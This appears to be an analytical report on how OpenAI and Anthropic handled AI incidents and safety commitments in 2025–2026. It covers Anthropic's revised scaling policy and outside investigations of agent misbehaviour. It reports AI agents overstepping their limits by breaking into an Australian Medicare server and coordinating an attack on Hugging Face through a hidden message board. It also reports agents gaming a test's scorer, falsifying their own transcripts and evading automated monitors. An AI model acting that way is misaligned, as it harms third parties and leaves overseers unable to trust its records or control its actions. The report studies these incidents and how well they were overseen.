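
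### Which promises OpenAI kept

Of OpenAI's promises, the easiest for outsiders to check is its promise to test for sycophancy before a launch. OpenAI kept it at least for GPT-5. Its published safety report for that model gave a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Because OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, the scores are stronger evidence that it was paying attention to the problem than that it had solved it.

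OpenAI had also said in its first post that users would be able to choose among several default personalities, and it added them in August 2025. This promise was easy to keep because the feature was also a selling point.

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour such as deception or an unhealthy personality as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. Outsiders can't tell from the released models whether OpenAI keeps this promise. They would need to know which launches testers objected to and how managers responded each time. OpenAI also promised an extra round of testing with volunteers, but only "in some cases", so that promise is nearly impossible to break.

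### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It tried to get non-public data from a national health institute, failed, and turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the site's server without a password, and it read public and non-public files.

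Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament and dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California. The site held totals and no individual patient records, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw any such records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

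OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the company reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, perhaps because of a time zone difference. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

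Some checking was sensible, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its server only on 15 September, so other intruders could probably have used it during the weeks OpenAI spent investigating.

The investigation also doesn't seem to have produced an accurate notice. In its e-mail, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). Less than three weeks later, in its public apology, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had accessed, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an agency told there is no evidence that its credentials were accessed has less reason to change them.

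OpenAI sent the e-mail to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about the breach. The agency's slowness accounts for part of that delay, but OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman about a week before the e-mail, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

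### An earlier incident, and an apology

A few days before the e-mail, OpenAI had been answering questions about another incident it had not disclosed. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but as Fortune describes it, the denial doesn't address the complaint about executives. The employees' claim remains an allegation, but if it is true, this was a clear case of suppressed dissent.

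OpenAI responded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Misalignment here means AI behaviour that the system's developer didn't intend. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks. The Australian notice went out within days of the wiki story, and it's hard to tell whether the publicity hastened it or the investigation happened to finish that week.

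Australians learned of the breach on 24 September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said both the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. Four days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the access and admitted that it "should have handled our response better". It disclosed activity at three more government bodies, including a state health department and a crime statistics office. It promised tighter network restrictions, technical help for the agencies and an Australian task force with independent experts.

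Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology in person at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Altman did not attend. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), Kwon told the inquiry that staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

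### What a public correction needs

Prompt disclosure matters most while people can still protect themselves. It is fairest to measure delay from when the company discovers the problem, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed, though slow detection is also a failure.

A correction should also establish who knew what before the harm. Some testers suspected that OpenAI's April update was flawed, so the company had to change how it makes decisions as well as improve its tests. Better tests might have been enough if nobody had suspected a problem.

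Outsiders need evidence to check the company's account, and the people who were harmed need a remedy, which may be quite different from a fix for future users. Finally, someone, preferably from outside the company, should check months later whether the promised changes happened.

| | GPT-4o update | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Withdrawn about five days after release began, explained in detail three days later | Agency told about four weeks after discovery, full public statement after nearly seven |
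| What was known, and by whom | Testers' doubts and the decision to overrule them, but not who decided | Discovery in August, with the reasons for the delay described only generally |
| Evidence released | Description of training and tests, without results | OpenAI's own account, and later the messages tabled in parliament |
| Remedy | Earlier version restored, nothing specific for users already harmed | Technical help for the agencies |
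| Later check | Sycophancy scores for GPT-5, measured by OpenAI | Independent model assessments, planned by the government |

OpenAI did better on most of these in 2025, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, and many complained at once, so OpenAI could not realistically have stayed silent. Its response to the GPT-4o update therefore shows that it can explain an error well when the public has already noticed it. The Medicare breach is a better test of whether OpenAI volunteers bad news, because hardly anyone outside the company could have known about it. The agency did hear from OpenAI before it heard from a journalist.

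The evidence about the breach also goes beyond OpenAI's statements. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's messages, and the minister released them in November. They embarrassed both sides and showed that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government's own correction is incomplete too. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident but withheld the review itself, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

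### Candour and lawsuits

A cautious lawyer would advise a company against much of this. A plaintiff's lawyer could read a jury OpenAI's admission that the April launch was "the wrong call", because American courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. But a plaintiff usually can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the company had been negligent. The legally safest course for a company may therefore be to fix the fault quickly and explain as little as possible.

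This is a serious objection, and experience in medicine only partly answers it. The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues found in a 2010 study that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the fall. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi later examined state laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court. They found that these laws did not generally reduce lawsuits, and made them more likely for doctors who don't perform surgery. One plausible reading is that admissions help when they come with compensation, but an apology alone may tell patients there is something to sue over. Neither of OpenAI's post-mortems on GPT-4o offered users compensation.

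Staying silent about a problem also carries legal risks. The New Mexico jury found against Meta partly because the company had hidden what it knew. HeadTopics reported that Australian police opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties. But the Australian government is planning an AI safety regulator and considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor, so the late notice probably explains much of the government's reaction.

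The Australian review also recommended mandatory reporting within a fixed time and asked the government to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. It compared these protections to the country's "Limited Use" rules, Bot Mutiny reported. When a company tells the cyber security authorities about an attack, those rules limit how the authorities may use the information, including for enforcement. Such protection should cover the report and not the conduct it describes. Otherwise a company could gain immunity for a reckless test by promptly reporting it, and injured people would lose their claims.

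Confidential reporting to a government would have helped Services Australia fix the flaw in August, but it would have done little for the public, who might never have heard of the breach. Australia could make the protection depend on the company publishing its own account within, say, 90 days of the repair, and set a later date for the regulator to check what has changed.

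## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and a public resignation, 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its promise to stop building more powerful AI whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic had not yet broken the promise, whereas OpenAI's public corrections dealt with harm that had already happened. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company, which makes the Claude models, has long presented itself as the AI developer most concerned with safety.

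Less than seven months later, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Two colleagues still at the company publicly agreed with some of what he said.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 3 model, for example, might substantially raise the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had to secure such a model against theft before training it, and could release it only if experts had tried hard to misuse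 it and failed.

Anthropic (2023) wrote that this scheme implied that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic had already addressed competitors in a footnote on how to measure risk, where it warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

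In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy. The pledge was still in version 2.2, from May 2025, the last version before the rewrite. Anthropic wrote there that "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

### When Anthropic would still stop

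Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

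| Situation | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or loses its lead |
| All leading competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless or secretive | Pause until safeguards are ready, except in an extreme emergency | No duty to delay |

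The last situation is probably the most likely of the three, and commercial pressure to continue would be strongest there. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" of its competitors' safeguards. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Under the 2023 policy, uncertainty about competitors was no reason to continue.

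Anthropic also changed the meaning of "highly capable" in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026. Under the new definition, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace but AI tools keep it at the old pace, AI has doubled the speed of research compared with what it would have been. The threshold has still not been crossed. The revision is defensible because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is some evidence against that. But the same definition determines when Anthropic must delay a model and when it must submit to outside review, so a technical edit can postpone both.

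### The argument for dropping the pledge

Anthropic (2026) argued in an announcement the same day that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It said the company that stopped would also lose much of its ability to study the most advanced systems and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

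Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose a powerful new system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic builds it first and 20% if a careless competitor does, and each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 12.5%. If Anthropic pauses, and its chance of being first falls to 10%, the risk rises to 18.5%. But a pause might also persuade governments and competitors to slow down together, which would reduce the risk to, say, 2%. If q is the chance of that, pausing is the safer choice when

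2q + 18.5(1 − q) < 12.5

or when q is above about 36%. Anthropic has reason to think the real chance is lower. It had hoped that governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, and by its account they have moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The result also depends on how much safer Anthropic is. If its own system carried a 15% risk instead of 5%, pausing would be the safer choice once q passed about 11%.

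Anthropic also had practical reasons for dropping the pledge. The thresholds were supposed to give clear warnings, but its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, and the tests alone don't show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported had ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Some safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

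Anthropic could have formally kept its pledge by defining the future safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It wrote that this would undermine the policy's intent, and admitted the problem instead. It also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it would explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Outsiders can read and dispute these reports, which makes them easier to check than a promise to pause at a threshold that nobody can measure.

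### Why critics think the pledge was worthless

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. Thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one.

A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the most obvious one. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Critics can also point to a financial motive. In June 2026, about four months after dropping the pledge, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. By September it was reportedly hoping for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with a standing promise to halt the work that investors are paying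 for. No public evidence shows that the share sale caused the change, and Anthropic gave other reasons. But those reasons don't rule out a commercial motive, because losing to competitors is nearly the same as losing revenue for a company in this position.

The timing also looks suspicious. On 10 February, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross one of the thresholds for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rules then in force required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic replaced those rules two weeks later. However, there are only limited grounds for suspicion, because crossing this threshold required a written safety case and did not automatically require a pause, and Anthropic published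 a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

The pledge did constrain Anthropic. To meet it, the company built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. By its own account, it did this at reasonable cost. The pledge therefore worked while compliance was affordable, but Anthropic withdrew it before it could be tested in a case where compliance was not.

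### Drift or open revision?

The February change was in most respects a revision rather than mission drift, because Anthropic announced it, listed what had failed and kept the old versions online. Anthropic had also disclosed small breaches of its own rules in 2024, including a round of tests that finished three days late.

But unlike the critics of OpenAI's restructuring, people outside Anthropic could object only after the decision, because the company published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, as its rules allow. Defenders of the change correctly note that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but it had also advertised the commitment to governments and should have expected people to rely on it.

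Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board approved the change unanimously, according to a TIME report relayed by Slashdot. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had a smaller role. Anthropic created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The trust can choose a majority of the directors, a power similar to the OpenAI Foundation's. Under every version of the policy, the board must consult the trust before making amendments but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic has not published the trust's advice on the pledge, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or had much time to consider it.

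The trust has since gained some real powers. If Anthropic's decision to proceed with a dangerous model rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees could use these powers to block decisions based on the reasoning that ended the pledge. However, they can't stop the board from rewriting the rules again except by replacing directors, which is slow.

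The announcement doesn't mention any internal disagreement, though a company with many safety researchers probably had some. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned the same month with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. No public evidence connects his departure to the policy. If Anthropic had published a summary of any objections and its answers to them, people could judge whether it had listened.

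The replacement for the pledge is only partly verifiable. Anthropic publishes its safety goals and grades its own progress, and about once a year a third party checks whether it followed its procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, though the trust can now request a review in other cases. In February no existing model required a review, though the company was running trials. The written rules for reviewers are good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything, and they may publish criticism of the company's conduct as long as they protect confidential information.

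Anthropic's staff were meant to provide another check. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised the complete Risk Reports to all employees with regular security clearance, who could object if the public version was misleading. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other staff still get a lightly redacted version. The concern about leaks is reasonable, but a smaller group of readers is less likely to include someone willing to object. Gradual weakening of the policy would show up in small changes like this one, and outsiders have a chance to notice them because Anthropic logs them.

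### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

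The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Leaving then is good evidence that he was sincere, but losing the shares isn't evidence of retaliation, since employees of most companies lose unvested shares when they leave. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had expected to lose shares he had already earned at OpenAI. By 2026 Anthropic's policy promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns.

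Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

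Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these beliefs, but not that the beliefs are true or that the company is acting irresponsibly. Still, Hubinger's remark about the missing plan weakens the argument for dropping the pledge, which is strongest if a powerful system is much safer in Anthropic's hands than in a competitor's. If nobody knows how to align such a system, the difference in safety may be small, and the case for pausing is stronger.

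Nolan reported no reply from Anthropic, and Marks said he was speaking only for himself. The company had evidently not frightened either man into silence, which counts in its favour, though a team leader whose job is to consider AI's dangers may be freer to express alarm than an engineer on a product team. Coxon later repeated his warning in testimony, according to the title of a video that accompanied CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* in October.

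His post was mainly a judgment about where the industry is heading, although he is often called a whistleblower. Nobody has reported that it revealed a secret document or a broken rule, and he doesn't seem to have claimed that Anthropic suppressed his views. His complaint is harder to remedy than suppression because, by his account, the company's staff understood the danger and continued anyway.

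### "Pacing the Frontier" and the effect of dissent

Two months before Coxon left, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 people signed, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan put the number above 1,300.

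Only 13 people had signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024, six of them anonymously. Signing in 2026 was much safer, and a junior employee had little to fear from putting her name beside a founder's. The 2024 signers had also wanted their employers to give up specific powers over staff, whereas the 2026 signers asked the government to act, so their employers could welcome the letter without changing anything. Some of the 2026 signers had the authority to slow down their own companies. They may have wanted rules that bind everyone for the same reason Anthropic gave in February, that a company stopping alone might only fall behind its competitors.

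Safe dissent is valuable because the public learns from it what insiders think, but managers can still ignore it. A company can even benefit from it, since frank employees make the company look honest.

It is hard to find a decision that the dissent of 2026 clearly changed. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to growing concern, including the letter. But their models had just taken unauthorised actions against real companies, which was reason enough to stop and investigate. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public release. Anthropic let METR's evaluators work inside the company that autumn, but public pressure was one of several possible reasons.

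After version 3.0 of the policy came out, readers told Anthropic that parts of it were unclear. In response, the company added in April that it might pause even when its rules didn't require it. By July the wording had become "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic said the addition did not significantly change the policy, which is correct, since the company had always been free to pause and still has no duty to do so in a close race.

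## The outside inquiries at OpenAI, summer 2026

The unauthorised actions that led OpenAI to pause some of its training also led it to let in outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, took part in two reviews at the company that summer. Three investigators reconstructed an attack by OpenAI's agents in the first review, and two researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents in the second. OpenAI controlled what the reviewers could see and publish in both, but only those in the first could tell readers whether anything important was missing.

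### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking skills, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found a place where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, gaining access to internal systems and private code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to its technical report. It connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in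 the next day, told the company, and publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

### Seven questions

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which it thought could take weeks or months. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, had also publicly urged an investigation. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July, without an order from any regulator. The plan gave the investigators two days at the company.

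METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions in the agreement. They included which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, and the test had contributed. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board.

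The investigators studied what the agents had done, but could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI's handling of the incident, including its staff's actions, was also out of scope.

That was a serious omission, because OpenAI's staff had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed testing two days later.

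OpenAI disclosed all this itself, and Axios reported it under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote that the significance of the agents' communication had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. This sounds like the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, but somebody may also have argued for stopping the tests and been overruled, and METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate whether that happened.

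### Six days at OpenAI

Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, conducted the investigation. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same report as METR's, so the two don't corroborate each other. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others, then 1.2 million entries from the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

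OpenAI invited the outside investigators back in early August. To measure how much their transcripts missed, they took a random sample from the message board and looked for the agents that had written the messages. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

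The company then invited the investigators back again and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. This time they matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set. Other inquiries could use the same check to test a company's claim that its records are complete. The check requires one set of records that the company hasn't filtered, and here the investigators couldn't fully rule out that agents had tampered with the message board.

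The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, they would have published without knowing this. OpenAI deserves credit for offering more time, but the investigators had no right to it.

The investigators could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used this model. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

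The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model for most of their analysis. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for them to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They disclosed these problems, but many of the figures in the report are rough estimates as a result.

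### What the agents wanted

In July, the usual explanation was that the agents had been searching for answers to the test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave much the same account in its August report, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer, the program that marks the exercises, worked. They hoped to fool it into passing them. Many already believed that their exercises had no solution. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right,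 most agents had both motives, and OpenAI's account was incomplete but not false.

The difference affects what a developer should fix. If agents act only to get answers, the developer can block their access to the answers. If they act to deceive whoever marks their work, the developer also has to ask whether its records of their behaviour are accurate.

The two reports seem to conflict about those records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, all of them apparently small trials. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the ones METR read, but neither report establishes whether they do. OpenAI commented on the investigators' drafts four times, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both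 came out on 26 August. Checking OpenAI's claims was also outside their remit.

The two accounts do agree that agents tried to deceive automated checks far more often than they tried to deceive people. METR added that at most six agents had considered alerting a human, and none had tried. Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, found METR's report alarming, and he resigned less than two weeks after it appeared.

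### The dispute over access

OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported friction over the scope of the inquiry. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outsiders could not view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, told colleagues that he feared METR would get too little access. OpenAI approved a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with the investigators. (It later dismissed him and two colleagues for reasons they dispute.)

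Managers heard Korbak's objection and gave him a role in the inquiry, so this is a poor example of suppressed dissent at that stage. Access grew over the next two weeks, but no public account establishes whether his objection contributed or whether the investigators' complaints about missing data were enough on their own.

Glaese's concern was reasonable. AI companies compete partly on the internal designs of their models, and one sentence about a successful design might save a competitor months of work. METR also reviews Anthropic's systems, so its staff learn about more than one competitor. According to its list of posts, METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and later probed its infrastructure. METR believed that no sensitive information had been exposed, but a company deciding what to share with it would want to know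 about the attacks. Even Anthropic, which agreed to much broader access that October, kept the designs of its models off limits.

This argument justifies withholding details of how OpenAI trained the research model. It is a weaker reason to limit the number of quotations, though a competitor might learn something from a model's reasoning. It hardly applies to the conduct of OpenAI's staff, because a list of who received each warning and what they did about it need not contain trade secrets.

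### The pilot

The second review began on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and ended on 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring as an embedded evaluator, someone who works inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and gave them devices that never left the premises, according to a Reuters report on CNA.

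They found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The findings applied only to the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than that and to let OpenAI redact information before publication. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they had also agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. METR did say that OpenAI had removed some findings, but readers of the summary can't tell where, how many or whether they mattered. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

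OpenAI had a better reason for secrecy here than in the first inquiry, since a published description of a weakness could help someone exploit it. Even a redaction can sometimes help an attacker, who would know where to look if a summary listed ten safeguards with one blacked out.

### Reading a report with hidden omissions

The August report opens with a statement that, apart from the marked removals, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The pilot's summary could not include the same assurance.

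To see how useful such a statement is, imagine 100 reviews. In 30, the evaluators find something embarrassing, and the company removes it from 20 of those reports before publication. In another 30, the company removes only genuine trade secrets, and in the remaining 40 it removes nothing. Readers see no embarrassing finding in 90 of the published reports, and the rules determine what they can conclude from that.

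| Rule | Reports with no embarrassing finding | How many hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Removals are invisible | 90, all alike | 20 (22%) |
| Evaluators mark every removal | 40 without marks | None |
| | 50 with marks | 20 (40%) |
| Evaluators also say whether anything important is missing | 70 where they say no | None |
| | 20 where they say yes | 20 (100%) |

The pilot falls between the first two rules, because readers know that OpenAI removed something but not whether it was trivial. They can still rely on the bad news in the summary, since OpenAI could have removed it and had no reason to want it invented. They can't infer that the published weaknesses were the worst ones, or that the monitoring was sound in areas the summary doesn't mention. They also can't tell whether OpenAI hid anything discreditable, which is a disadvantage for the company if it made the redactions only for security.

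The reliability of a statement about redactions depends on the judgment of the people who write it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier exercise with AI companies, METR admitted that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note, that it had sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim, and that its need for good relations with companies had affected how hard it resisted redactions. In the August inquiry, the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. They wrote that this had influenced some of their editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

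METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it does need OpenAI's permission for access to the company. That dependence could lead to institutional capture even when the evaluators are honest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, required by law if companies wouldn't offer it.

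The complaint is partly right. The August inquiry was independent in its funding and, as far as anyone can tell, in its conclusions, but investigators who need a company's consent to publish are not fully independent. The pilot was even less independent, although a time limit on withholding findings could have met much of OpenAI's security concern, because describing a weakness is usually much less dangerous once the company has repaired it. The evaluators could have checked the repairs and then published what they had held back.

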